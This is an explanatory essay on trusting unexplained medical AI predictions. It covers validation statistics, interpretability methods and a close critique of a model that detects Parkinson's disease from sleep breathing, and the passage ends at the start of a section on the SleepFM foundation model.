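# Medical AI predictions that are validated but unexplained

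## What it means to detect a disease without understanding the evidence

Medical AI models use a patient's scans, recordings or notes to estimate whether the patient has a disease or is likely to develop one. Many of them do something a trained person can also do, such as finding a tumour on an X-ray, so a doctor can check the result against the same X-ray. Other models detect disease from data in which clinicians see no sign of it. In *Artificial intelligence-enabled detection and assessment of Parkinson’s disease using nocturnal breathing signals*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2022) described a model that detects Parkinson's disease from a night of breathing, which they say no physician can do.

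*Stop comparing spells* (Mangalam and Kiyono, 2026), an essay on mathematical methods in medicine, describes a model that gives the patient in bed 4 a 73% chance of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within six hours. Suppose the patient's vital signs are normal and nobody can find an infection, but the model is right and sepsis sets in that evening. The doctor still has to decide in the afternoon, when she cannot tell whether the score came from a subtle drift in the vital signs or from a chance resemblance between this patient's medication list and those of earlier sepsis patients. She has only the score and the model's past results. Can past results justify acting on a score that nobody can explain, and if so, what kind of results are needed?

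Researchers disagree about whether testing is enough to justify trusting a model nobody can explain. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) argues that trust should rest on rigorous testing and on studies of how a model affects care. It adds that doctors may dismiss a sound model because its explanation clashes with what they already believe. Mangalam and Kiyono think that relying on testing alone leaves medicine with methods whose failures nobody can diagnose. Prince and Savulescu take a middle position in *When is black-box AI justifiable to use in healthcare?* (2026). They would permit a black box (a model whose route from input to output people cannot follow) if it is highly accurate and reliable and if conditions such as patient consent and regulatory oversight are met.

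Some defenders add that doctors are opaque too. *From Klebsiella and Candida to artificial intelligence*, a perspective by infectious-disease doctors, reports the argument that expert clinicians act on subtle signs they could not fully describe. That seems true, but it could equally be a reason to test doctors' hunches more strictly.

### Computation, cue and mechanism

Understanding a prediction can mean knowing how the model computes its output, which pattern in the data (the cue) the prediction depends on, or which biological process (the mechanism) links the cue to the disease. A person can know any one of these without knowing the others.

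Electrocardiographs, which record the heart's electrical activity, report a number that warns of dangerous heart rhythms when it is too high. The machine measures how long the heart's lower chambers take to activate and recover electrically (the QT interval) and corrects for heart rate, since the interval shortens as the heart speeds up. One common correction is Bazett's formula:

QTc = QT / √RR

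where RR is the time between two beats, in seconds. A schoolchild with a calculator can do this computation without knowing that the numbers come from a heart. A nurse may know that the warning depends on a long QT interval, and have no idea which formula the machine applies or why a long interval is dangerous. And a physiologist may understand exactly how slow electrical recovery sets off an abnormal rhythm, without knowing that this machine measures it.

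Readers can also check a formula's arithmetic without learning whether it follows the physiology. Suppose a heart beats 100 times a minute, so that RR is 0.6 seconds, and the measured QT is 350 milliseconds. Bazett's formula gives a corrected QT of 452 milliseconds, while Fridericia's, which uses the cube root, gives 415. Mangalam and Kiyono, who use these formulas as an example, note that Bazett's overcorrects at high heart rates and that the choice of formula can decide whether a doctor withholds a drug.

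Sullivan (2022), a philosopher of science, argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to learning about a disease from an opaque model is "link uncertainty", a shortage of evidence connecting the model to the thing in the world it is supposed to capture, rather than the unread computation. This seems right for medicine, but someone usually has to know what a cue is before they can gather evidence about it. The cue may turn out to be a shortcut, which is correlated with the disease in the study data although the disease does not produce it, as with the X-ray models that picked up the hospital or the scanner.

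Researchers can sometimes find the cue without interpreting the model's computation, by changing the input and recording how the output changes. Mangalam and Kiyono suggest checking whether the sepsis score would change if the patient's lactate, which often builds up in the blood during sepsis, were lower. This is easy with a table of blood results but much harder with a raw recording, where no single number represents anything doctors have a name for.

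### How training produces an opaque model

Many of these models are neural networks, and there is nothing mysterious about how engineers build them. They start with a large set of past records, each in the form of numbers and each with a label: this person had the disease, that person did not. The network itself is a stack of simple calculations in layers. Each unit in a layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve:

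output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is a constant that training also adjusts, and f is the curve. (It has to be a curve. With straight lines the whole stack would collapse into a single weighted sum.) In a model that detects one disease, the last layer typically gives a score between 0 and 1. The weights begin as random numbers, so the early scores are worthless, and training then repeats a short cycle:

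1. Run some of the records through the network and collect the scores.
2. Measure how far the scores are from the labels.
3. Work backwards through the layers to calculate, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error. Engineers call this backpropagation.
4. Move every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

After many rounds of training, the error stops falling and the engineers freeze the weights. No step in this process refers to biology, so the model can learn any pattern that lowers the error, whether it comes from the disease or from the hospital's paperwork.

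A large network can have hundreds of millions of weights, and its engineers can print out every one. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) describes the weights as available to inspection but not surveyable. No single weight stands for tremor or for age. A doctor can see all the arithmetic behind her patient's score of 0.8 and still not understand why the patient received it. Joel Dudley helped build Deep Patient, a 2016 network that predicted 78 medical problems from hospital records. Sullivan quotes him as saying "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". She thinks this needs qualifying, since the builders know how they trained the model and, in outline, how it operates.

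How a model's weights came to have their values is also unclear. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, take up a distinction between inference opacity, where experts cannot say why an input leads to an output, and training opacity, where they cannot say how the data led to the weights. Tiny changes in the data, even in the order of the records, can alter the finished model. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that full access to the learning process does not remove training opacity. Commercial secrecy is a separate problem, since a company can hide a model that would be easy to understand.

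### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

One response is to replace opaque models with interpretable ones, which are simple enough that a person can follow how each input changes the output. Logistic regression, a standard method in medical statistics, is the usual example. It gives each input one coefficient, and raising e to the power of that coefficient gives the factor by which the odds of disease change. If the coefficient for smoking is 0.69, the model doubles the odds for a smoker, other things being equal. Many neural networks have no such figure for any input. *Role of artificial intelligence in ICU therapeutic decision-making for severe infections* draws this contrast for intensive care.

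The other response is to keep the opaque model and add a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. A heat map colours the parts of an image that, according to the method, influenced the output. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) assigns each input a share of the difference between the patient's score and the average score. If the average is 0.10 and the patient scores 0.30, SHAP might attribute 0.12 of the difference to age, 0.05 to a blood result and 0.03 to everything else. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of the patient's data, records how the score changes, and fits a simple model that approximates the opaque one for similar patients.

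Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the classic argument against relying on explanations of black box models. If an explanation matched the original model everywhere, it would equal that model, and nobody would need the opaque one. So the explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user does not know where. Rudin also shows that, for a photograph of a husky, the heat map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the one for "transverse flute". A heat map therefore shows at best where in the image the cue lies, not what the cue is. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* notes that SHAP and LIME do not by themselves establish a biological mechanism.

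Hatherley and colleagues accept that post hoc explanations are approximations but still defend them. They argue that an approximate explanation can help a doctor predict how the model will behave, and that human experts also give explanations that do not match how they reached their judgements. Whether clinicians make better decisions with these explanations has to be tested by experiment.

Rudin prefers models that are interpretable from the start, and she denies that they must be less accurate. Her evidence includes a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, where different algorithms on the same fixed data differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came when her team could read the results, find mistakes in the data and correct them. Her case is strongest where the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure. She thinks engineers can make image models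 partly interpretable too without losing accuracy, and she may be right. But it is not obvious how far this helps with data like the breathing recordings, where nobody could have told the engineers in advance which features of the trace were meaningful.

### Measuring how often a model is right

People can count a model's successes without understanding the evidence behind them. Sensitivity is the share of sick people that a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people that it clears. Both depend on the cut-off, the score above which a person counts as positive.

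The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the model scores a random sick person above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three sick people score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three healthy people score 0.8, 0.45 and 0.1. The sick person scores higher in six of the nine possible pairs of a sick and a healthy person, so the AUC is 0.67. Changing the cut-off changes the test's results but not its AUC. With a cut-off of 0.5, the test catches two of the three sick people and clears two of the three healthy ones. With a cut-off of 0.35, it catches all three sick people but clears only one healthy person.

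A patient who has just had a positive result needs a different number, the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged people who have the disease. It depends on prevalence, the share of the whole group who have it:

PPV = sens × prev / (sens × prev + (1 − spec) × (1 − prev))

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are true. Suppose 1,000 people take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 10% of them have the disease. The test flags 90 of the 100 sick people and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy people, so half of the alarms are false. If the prevalence is 1%, the same test produces 9 true alarms and 99 false ones, and the PPV falls to about 8%. A study that recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people can therefore make a model look far more useful than it would be in a general clinic.

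A sepsis model is well calibrated if its scores match how often patients develop sepsis, so that about 73 in 100 patients given a score of 73% do. The AUC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients, and halving every score would leave that ranking unchanged. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, warn that when a model performs poorly on new patients, its calibration is more likely to be at fault than its ranking.

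### What each step of validation can rule out

Researchers call testing a model "validation". Collins and colleagues are wary of the word because people take "validated" to mean approved, even though a model's performance normally varies between places and periods and no study can prove that it will always be valid.

The least informative way to test a model is to score it on the same records used to build it. Collins and colleagues show how misleading this can be with data on 20,207 trauma patients. They predicted death from four clinical measurements and ten noise variables unrelated to the outcome. On the full data, the AUC was 0.815. When they built the model on small samples and scored it on those same samples, the AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

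Researchers can correct for this by testing the model on held-out data, which are records kept out of training. In cross-validation, for example, they divide the records into, say, five groups, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each group has served as the test. Collins and colleagues generally prefer such methods to a single random split, which in a small dataset leaves too few records for either training or testing. A good result makes it unlikely that the model has merely memorised its training records, but it cannot rule out a shortcut, because the held-out patients went through the same scanners and the same clerks coded their notes.

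External validation tests the finished model on patients from institutions that took no part in building it. Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, say that it examines transportability, which is whether the model still works somewhere else. A model that depends on one hospital's scanner should do worse at another hospital, so external validation can expose that dependence. But it will not expose a shortcut or a labelling error that both hospitals share. Collins and colleagues also caution that datasets which merely happen to be available give limited and often misleading information. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, write that external validation is "often neglected".

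These tests mostly use old records, which can include a drug or billing code entered after the diagnosis that reveals it to the model. In a prospective study, researchers apply the model to patients as they arrive, before anyone knows the outcome, so the model cannot use information recorded later. If the study enrolls every patient, it also includes the poor recordings and missing values that a tidy research dataset leaves out. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* treats the two approaches as equally important, since old records let developers test on larger and more varied groups. Neither approach shows that using the model makes patients healthier.

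A prediction benefits patients only if somebody does something useful with it. *Development and evaluating multimarker models for guiding treatment decisions* describes a randomised trial design in which researchers randomly assign patients either to the usual treatment or to care in which patients or their doctors see the predictions, and then compare results. Such a trial can reveal problems that accuracy figures can't, such as warnings that come too late, doctors who ignore them, or false alarms that lead to harmful treatment. Because the groups are formed at random, a difference in outcomes is unlikely to come from one group having been sicker at the start. The result is still an average for the hospitals and years in which the trial ran, and a model that helps most patients could harm a small group without changing that average much. A successful trial also doesn't identify which cue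 in the data the model relies on.

A model can become less accurate when the hospital buys a new scanner or its doctors change which tests they order. Monitoring, which compares predictions with outcomes for as long as the hospital uses the model, can catch this decline, but only after some patients have had wrong scores. Treatment can also distort the comparison. If the model flags a patient, the doctor gives antibiotics and sepsis never develops, the records show a false alarm even if the model was right. A hospital that knows its model depends on some feature of one scanner's images can retest the model before replacing the scanner, but without that knowledge it may have no reason to retest until errors have begun to accumulate.

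## Parkinson's disease detected from breathing during sleep

Parkinson's disease slowly destroys brain cells that produce dopamine, a chemical the brain needs to control movement. Doctors diagnose it mainly from tremor, stiffness and slowness, which tend to appear several years after the disease begins. Yang and colleagues cite estimates that 50–80% of those cells have degenerated by then. Brain scans and tests of blood or spinal fluid can detect the disease with good accuracy, but they are too costly and invasive to repeat often.

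James Parkinson, the London doctor who described the disease in 1817, noted that it had some connection with breathing. Dina Katabi, the computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who led the 2022 study, says in MIT News' *Artificial intelligence model can detect Parkinson’s from breathing patterns* that his observation prompted her team to try to detect the disease from breathing, without measuring movement.

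### From a night of breathing to a score

The team recorded breathing in two ways. In a sleep laboratory, the patient wears a belt around the chest or abdomen that registers each rise and fall. At home, a box that looks like a Wi-Fi router sends out very weak radio waves, and software works out the sleeper's breathing from the reflections. The two methods agreed well in 326 people at the sleep laboratory of Massachusetts General Hospital, with an average correlation of 0.91 between the radio and belt signals.

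Either way, the model receives ten numbers per second, or 288,000 for an eight-hour night. The researchers drop nights that are shorter than two hours or have a distorted signal, then rescale each remaining night to the same average and spread. This removes the overall size of the breaths, so the model has to rely on their shape, timing or relative size.

A neural network then processes the night in three steps:

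1. An encoder turns the trace into a sequence of features, which are lists of numbers that summarise short stretches of breathing. Some of its layers combine neighbouring moments, and others carry information along the night.
2. A second part gives every stretch an attention weight and uses the weights to average the features over the whole night.
3. A classifier turns this average into a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 counts as Parkinson's disease.

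If h₁ to hₙ are the features of the n stretches and a₁ to aₙ are their attention weights, the average is:

g = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

Such a network is hard to train because a whole night of breathing has only one label, patient or control. The team therefore also trained the network to predict the sleeper's brain waves from the same breathing. Sleep laboratories record brain waves with electrodes on the scalp (an electroencephalogram, or EEG), so the correct answers were already available. For each second, the network had to estimate how the EEG's power was divided among four frequency bands, from the slow delta waves of deep sleep (0.5–4 cycles per second) to the fast beta waves (13–30). This gave the network thousands of labels per night to learn from instead of one, and the finished model still needs only the breathing.

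When the researchers removed the additional task, the AUC fell by almost 40%, which would leave the model close to guessing. The model therefore seems to detect Parkinson's disease through features of breathing that also track brain activity, but this result gives only a vague idea of what those features are.

People with Parkinson's disease supplied 59% of the radio data but less than 2% of the belt data, so a network could have lowered its training error just by identifying the sensor. To prevent this shortcut, the researchers trained two further networks to predict the sensor from the encoder's features, one for patients and one for controls, and trained the encoder to make those predictions fail. They used two because sensor and disease were so closely linked that training against a single network might have pushed the encoder to discard genuine signs of the disease. They also report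 the accuracy for each sensor separately, and identifying the sensor cannot help a model rank people who all used the same one.

### The patients and the accuracy figures

The study used 11,964 nights of breathing data from 757 patients and 6,914 controls. The participants came from several hospitals and research projects, which used different methods to determine who had the disease.

| Dataset | Sensor | Patients | Controls | How the researchers identified patients |
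|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic | Belt | 644 | 1,276 | Diagnosis code in the records |
| Sleep Heart Health Study | Belt | 13 | 2,617 | Use of Parkinson's drugs |
| MrOS, a study of older men | Belt | 48 | 2,827 | Participant's report of a doctor's diagnosis |
| Massachusetts General Hospital | Belt | 27 | 120 | Clinical criteria |
| Massachusetts General Hospital | Radio | 0 | 8 | No patients |
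| Udall study | Radio | 14 | 6 | Clinical criteria |
| Michael J. Fox Foundation study | Radio | 11 | 4 | Clinical criteria |
| MIT study | Radio | 0 | 56 | No patients |

The researchers kept the Mayo Clinic data for a final test, so 85% of the patients played no part in building the model. The model learned what Parkinson's disease looks like from only 113 patients, 88 of them with belt recordings. If anything, this makes the Mayo result more impressive. But 113 people can't represent all forms of the disease, and the researchers say they did not examine whether the model works equally well for different subtypes.

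On the belt recordings from the other institutions, the model reached an AUC of 0.889 in cross-validation, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 79%. The 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, is 70% to 88%. On the radio recordings of 25 patients and 28 controls of similar age, the AUC was 0.906 and the sensitivity 86%. Although there were fewer patients, the confidence interval for this sensitivity is much narrower, 84% to 88%, because the calculation treats their 1,263 nights as if each came from a different person. One patient's nights resemble each other, so the real uncertainty must be considerably larger.

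The Mayo Clinic test is the most informative because the hospital had no part in the model's development, it supplied 1,920 people, and its patients and controls had their sleep recorded over the same period, from January 2020 to July 2021. The model achieved an AUC of 0.851, with a sensitivity of 80.12% and a specificity of 72.65%. It lost only a little accuracy in a new hospital, so it probably did not merely memorise its training data.

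### What the figures would mean in screening

A third of the people in the Mayo Clinic test had Parkinson's disease, far more than in any general population, so the PPV would be much lower in screening. Suppose that doctors used the model to screen 10,000 people of whom 1%, or 100, have the disease:

- true alarms: 100 × 0.8012 ≈ 80
- false alarms: 9,900 × (1 − 0.7265) ≈ 2,700
- PPV: 80 / (80 + 2,700) ≈ 3%

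About 97 of every 100 alarms would be false. With the same sensitivity and specificity but the study's own prevalence, the PPV is about 60%:

| Share who have the disease | True alarms per 10,000 people | False alarms per 10,000 people | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 2,708 | 3% |
| 10% | 801 | 2,462 | 25% |
| 33.5% (Mayo Clinic test) | 2,687 | 1,818 | 60% |

A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 0.8012 / 0.2735, or about 2.9, for any patient. This helps when the odds are already substantial, but it is almost useless at 1% prevalence, where the odds are 1 to 99. At that prevalence, a negative result lowers the chance of disease from 1% to about 0.3%.

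Nearly all of the model's alarms were false in one of the study's datasets, the Sleep Heart Health Study, a project on heart disease and sleep. Only 13 of its 2,630 participants counted as Parkinson's patients. When the researchers retrained the model without this dataset and then tested it on these participants, the sensitivity was 76.92% and the specificity 83.45%. These percentages correspond to 10 true alarms and about 433 false ones, so the PPV was slightly over 2%, even though the AUC was a respectable 0.857.

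By the same arithmetic, a score of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance of Parkinson's disease. The researchers calibrated the scores so that 0.5 could serve as the cut-off for both sensors. A doctor who read a score of 0.6 as a probability would badly overestimate the risk for most people with that score.

The radio sensor can record every night, which could reduce errors. When the researchers took each person's median score over many nights, the model classified all 25 patients and all 28 controls correctly. This is encouraging, but 28 correct results out of 28 are still compatible with a false alarm rate of about 10%, which at 1% prevalence would produce ten false alarms for every true one. Averaging also removes only the errors that change from night to night. If somebody breathes every night in a way that the model mistakes for Parkinson's disease, more recordings won't correct the error.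 The controls were also easy to distinguish from patients. The MIT study recruited healthy volunteers, and the Udall study took only controls in generally good health, without any disorder that causes involuntary movements or affects walking.

The researchers imagine placing the sensor only in the homes of people who already have Parkinson's disease or face a high risk of it, such as carriers of certain mutations in the LRRK2 gene. A doctor would follow up any alarm. If 10% of such a group had the disease, a quarter of the alarms from a single night would be correct, which might be enough to justify an examination by a neurologist.

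Early detection is the most attractive use of the model, but it has the least evidence. MrOS recorded its participants' sleep on two visits about six years apart, and 12 men were diagnosed with Parkinson's disease between the two. The model flagged nine of the 12 from their first recordings, a rate of 75% with a confidence interval of roughly 43% to 95%. The 12 men had clearly higher scores than 476 controls of similar age who remained undiagnosed. But if the model's specificity was 76%, as it was on MrOS as a whole, it would also have flagged about 115 of the controls. Some of the nine may also have already had a tremor that no doctor had diagnosed, in which case the model detected their disease before diagnosis but not before symptoms.

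### Severity and progression

Doctors measure the severity of Parkinson's disease with a long questionnaire and examination called the MDS-UPDRS, on which higher scores mean worse symptoms. A separate branch of the model estimates this score from breathing. For the 53 people in the radio comparison, the estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the real scores, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

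That number sounds like very strong evidence that breathing reveals how ill a patient is. It isn't, because the 53 people include the 28 controls, who score near zero. (Eighteen of them had no score at all, so the researchers gave them the average of the other controls.) The patients averaged about 60 points and the controls about 4. Imagine a crude model that cannot tell a mild case from a severe one and simply gives every patient 60 and every control 4. Its correlation with the real scores would be the square root of the share of the variance that lies between the two groups. Using the averages and spreads that the paper gives for each dataset:

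r = √(between-group variance / total variance) ≈ √(780 / 970) ≈ 0.90

So a model with no information about severity among patients would already reach about 0.90. The real model's 0.94 suggests that it captures something more, but a correlation calculated among the 25 patients alone would be a far better measure of how much.

The evidence on progression comes from small groups in the Udall study, where the researchers compared 13 patients with themselves after six months and 12 after a year. The model's severity estimates rose significantly over both periods, while the doctors' ratings did not. The researchers attribute this to the number of measurements, since the model's estimate is the median over a month of nights and the doctor's rating comes from one visit. When they gave the model only one night at each point, its rise was no longer significant either. They also repeated the analysis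 with only those patients whose treatment had stayed the same, and the rise remained significant, though only just at six months (P = 0.049).

Chunga, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Technologies for Symptom Monitoring in Parkinson Disease*, describe this as better tracking of the disease than traditional assessment provides. That may be too generous, because the averaging explains why the model's estimates are less noisy but doesn't show that they measure the disease getting worse. The doctors' ratings at six months tended to go down, suggesting improvement (P = 0.98 in a one-tailed test for an increase). The doctors may well have been wrong, since Parkinson's disease does not normally improve. But if they were, nothing else in the study confirms that the model was right, and a slow change in the patients' sleep for some other reason could produce the same estimates.

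### Drugs as a possible cue

In the Sleep Heart Health Study, the researchers counted people as patients if they took drugs for Parkinson's disease. Some of these drugs also treat restless legs, so a few of the 13 patients may not have had Parkinson's disease. More importantly, if the drugs affect sleep or breathing, a model trained on these labels could easily use that effect to identify patients. The same problem could affect the other datasets, because most people with a diagnosis receive treatment. For example, the 27 patients in the Massachusetts General Hospital dataset could take part only if they had been on a stable drug regimen for at least four weeks.

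A model that detected treatment rather than the disease itself would do well in almost every test described so far. This includes the external validation at the Mayo Clinic, where the patients already had a diagnosis and many presumably took the same drugs. But the model would fail in undiagnosed people, the group in which doctors most want it to work.

Katabi's group has since shown that drug use can be detected from breathing during sleep. In *Transformer Model Detects Antidepressant Use From a Single Night of Sleep*, Mirzazadeh, Cadavid and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise people who take antidepressants, using 62,000 nights from over 20,000 people. Like the Parkinson's model, it learned to reconstruct brain waves from breathing. The average AUC was 0.84, with 0.85 on the Sleep Heart Health Study and 0.82 on MrOS, the two projects that supplied most of the controls for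 the Parkinson's model. The model's scores rose with the dose. They also changed over several weeks in individual people who started or stopped a drug, which is hard to explain except by the treatment or its effect on the illness.

Mirzazadeh and colleagues did not test drugs for Parkinson's disease, and they acknowledge that depression itself alters sleep, which may account for some of their result. Still, their finding makes the treatment explanation considerably more plausible than it was in 2022. Antidepressants may also have directly helped the model detect Parkinson's, because depression is common in people with the disease.

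Against this stand the nine men whom the model flagged before their diagnosis, who presumably took no Parkinson's drugs at the time. They are the best evidence that the model detects more than treatment, but there are only nine of them. The Udall data are ambiguous. From one night, the model detected the disease with an accuracy of 86.5% in patients who had had it for less than five years and 93.9% in those who had had it for more than ten. That is what one would expect if the disease leaves a growing mark on breathing, and also if doctors prescribe more medicine as the years go by. (The first group had six people and the second had four, so the trend may mean nothing.)

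Testing newly diagnosed patients before they begin treatment would separate the two explanations much better. Such patients can be recruited. Chunga and colleagues describe WATCH-PD, a 12-month study that used smartwatches and phones to follow people with early, untreated Parkinson's disease. If the breathing model gave high scores to untreated patients like these, the drug explanation would be much weaker.

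### Hospitals as a possible cue

The Massachusetts General Hospital dataset has a more obvious flaw. Its controls attended the hospital's sleep laboratory in Boston between 2019 and 2021, but its patients came from clinics at Northwestern University and Rush University between 2007 and 2012. Equipment and recording practices could easily have differed between the two groups.

The rules for admitting patients created another, less visible difference between them and the controls. The patients had to be unusually sleepy during the day, and the study excluded anyone with substantial sleep apnoea (repeated pauses in breathing) or with many leg movements that disturbed sleep. The description of the controls mentions no such exclusions, and people often visit sleep laboratories because a doctor suspects apnoea. A model could therefore have separated many of the patients from the controls because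 their breathing paused less often, which has nothing to do with Parkinson's disease. These 27 people made up almost a third of the patients whose belt recordings were used to train the model.

The model could also have gained accuracy by recognising which dataset a recording came from. About 18% of the people in the belt data from Massachusetts General Hospital had Parkinson's, compared with 0.5% in the Sleep Heart Health Study and 1.7% in MrOS. The AUC of 0.889 comes from pooling all three, so giving higher scores to every recording that resembled the hospital's could have raised it.

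Yang and colleagues address this worry by removing one institution at a time, retraining the model on the rest and testing it on the institution they removed. The AUC was 0.857 on the Sleep Heart Health Study and 0.874 on MrOS, and they conclude that "the accuracy is not due to leveraging institution-related information". This is convincing for these two datasets because each project recorded its patients and controls under the same protocol, so a model that had only learned to recognise institutions would separate them no better than chance. The Mayo Clinic result, which comes from far more patients, supports the same conclusion.

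The corresponding figures for the radio data deserve less weight. The paper reports 0.892 for the Michael J. Fox Foundation study, 0.884 for the Udall study, 0.974 for Massachusetts General Hospital and 0.916 for MIT. The last two datasets included nobody with Parkinson's, so an AUC cannot be calculated for them. Their figures must measure something else, perhaps the share of nights that the model classified correctly. By that measure, a model that called everybody healthy would score perfectly on both datasets.

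Leaving out an institution also cannot reveal whether the model uses a cue that accompanies the disease everywhere, such as drugs or age. The researchers used controls of similar age for the radio tests and for the men with a later diagnosis, but they describe the Mayo Clinic controls only as adults who had a sleep recording there during the same months. If those controls were younger on average, the model could have gained some accuracy from the ordinary effects of ageing on sleep. The study therefore makes it unlikely that the model depends on the hospital, but it does not rule out other explanations.

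### What attention weights can explain

The attention weights are the most direct evidence about the cue. The researchers compared the weights with the sleep stages and brain waves at the same moments, using 736 nights from patients and 7,844 from controls. The weights for controls were high during light and deep sleep and when delta waves were strong. For patients, they were high around the times they fell asleep or woke up, and when beta waves were strong.

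This fits what doctors already know. People with Parkinson's disease get less light and deep sleep and wake more often, and EEG studies have found that they have weaker delta waves and stronger beta waves during sleep outside the dreaming (REM) stage. The model may be detecting this broken sleep through its effect on breathing. However, one of the studies that Yang and colleagues cite for the altered brain waves also examined how dopamine treatment affects them, so the match does not rule out that the model is detecting the effects of drugs.

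Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's output at all. Defenders point out that the weights, unlike a heat map, are part of the computation that produced the score, so a stretch of the night with a weight of zero adds nothing to the average g. Critics argue, for three reasons, that a large weight doesn't show that a stretch mattered.

A stretch contributes its weight multiplied by its features, so a heavily weighted stretch contributes almost nothing if its features are close to zero. Very different weights can also produce the same score. If two stretches both have a feature value of 2, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give an average of 2, and so do weights of 0.1 and 0.9, although an observer would name a different stretch as the important one in each case. The features of one moment can also contain information from another, because the encoder has layers that carry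 information along the night before it assigns any weights. A high weight at a 3 a.m. awakening might depend on something in the deep sleep before it.

The critics seem right about what the weights can prove, but the analysis is still useful because it suggests where in the night to look. Researchers could test that suggestion by replacing the breathing around each awakening with quiet breathing from elsewhere in the same night and seeing whether the score falls. They could also check whether people who wake often for other reasons, such as insomnia, get high scores. The model's specificity was lower among the Mayo Clinic's sleep patients than in the Sleep Heart Health Study. That would be expected if other kinds of bad sleep also raise the model's score, but the two groups differ in too many ways to be sure that this is the reason.

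The comparison itself also has two problems. Patients spend more of the night awake, so a model that spread its attention evenly across the night would place more of it on waking in patients than in controls, unless the calculation corrects for the time spent in each stage. The sleep stages may also be scored less reliably in patients. *Fully-automated sleep staging for Parkinson’s disease and isolated REM sleep behavior disorder* reports that scoring sleep by hand is especially hard in people with diseases of this kind, and that experts tend to disagree about the same recordings that software scores badly.

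That paper also calls isolated REM sleep behaviour disorder, in which people act out their dreams, a key early marker of Parkinson's disease. The disorder appears years before the tremor. However, the attention analysis emphasises falling asleep and waking up, and the Massachusetts General Hospital group excluded people with the disorder. Any early sign the model has found is therefore probably not just this disorder.

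Yang and colleagues list several ways Parkinson's disease might affect breathing: weak breathing muscles, disordered breathing during sleep, and damage to areas of the brainstem that control breathing. The study they cite for the brainstem examined multiple system atrophy, a different disease with similar symptoms. This matters because they did not test whether the model can distinguish Parkinson's from such conditions. The model did distinguish Parkinson's from Alzheimer's disease with an AUC of 0.895, but some people in that comparison were labeled based on the drugs they took for each disease, so the earlier concern about treatment applies here too.

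The researchers say that how the breathing symptoms of Parkinson's disease develop is only partly understood. Although James Parkinson remarked on the link with breathing two centuries ago, physicians still cannot detect the disease from breathing, so a neurologist who disagreed with the model could not cite anything in the trace as evidence.

An interpretable model could show how much of the result ordinary sleep measurements explain. For antidepressants, Mirzazadeh and colleagues compared their network with models that used standard measurements, such as the time until the first REM sleep and the number of awakenings. Those models reached an average AUC of 0.75, or 0.77 with brain-wave measurements added, against 0.84 for the network. Yang and colleagues compared their Parkinson's model with two other machine learning methods, which did much worse, but both also used the breathing signal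 rather than quantities a sleep doctor would recognise. If a model using a short list of sleep measurements came close to the Parkinson's model's 0.889, those measurements would explain much of the result.

Chunga and colleagues describe a model that separates people with Parkinson's disease from controls using 14 movement measurements from a wearable sensor, including walking speed, number of steps and turning speed. Its AUC was 0.87. The two models were tested on different groups, so these numbers can't be used to rank them, but a doctor can see why someone who walks and turns slowly might have Parkinson's disease. To justify using the breathing model, researchers would have to show that it finds people whom such measurements miss, which is most likely in the years before movement changes.

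### Developments since 2022

As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have replicated the breathing model. A March 2026 review of digital tools for Parkinson's disease by Chunga and colleagues cites only the 2022 study on using radio waves to detect the disease from breathing. Some of them work at the University of Rochester, which took part in that study, so they were well placed to know of any follow-up. It is unclear whether any later clinical trial has used the model or whether any regulator has reviewed it.

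The closest support comes from a different kind of model. *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2* (Thapa, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used full sleep recordings to predict later diagnoses of Parkinson's disease in two health systems, with concordance indices of 0.915 and 0.853. The concordance index is related to the AUC but takes account of when people fall ill. These results strengthen the case that sleep contains early signs of the disease, but they do not confirm the breathing model, because the recordings also included brain, heart and muscle signals, and the predictions also used age, sex and body mass index.

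Independent testing matters more than usual here because Katabi co-founded Emerald Innovations, a company that works on the radio sensor. The recordings from the Sleep Heart Health Study and MrOS are public, but the Mayo Clinic recordings, which cover 85% of the patients, are not. The team offers its code for non-commercial research under a formal agreement, so an outside group could repeat part of the work now, though with only 61 patients.

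## One night of sleep used to predict 130 diseases

The 2022 breathing model was built to detect a single disease, and its researchers had few recordings from people with it. In *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues (2026) trained a network called SleepFM on sleep recordings without any diagnoses, then fitted it to more than 1,000 diseases at once. SleepFM is a foundation model, a general-purpose network that engineers later adapt to particular tasks.

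The data consist of about 585,000 hours of polysomnography from roughly 65,000 people. Polysomnography is an overnight test in a sleep laboratory that records brain waves, eye movements, heartbeat, muscle activity and breathing. More than half of the recordings (35,052) come from Stanford's sleep clinic. The researchers linked only these to full health records, so the finding about 130 diseases is based on one clinic's patients.

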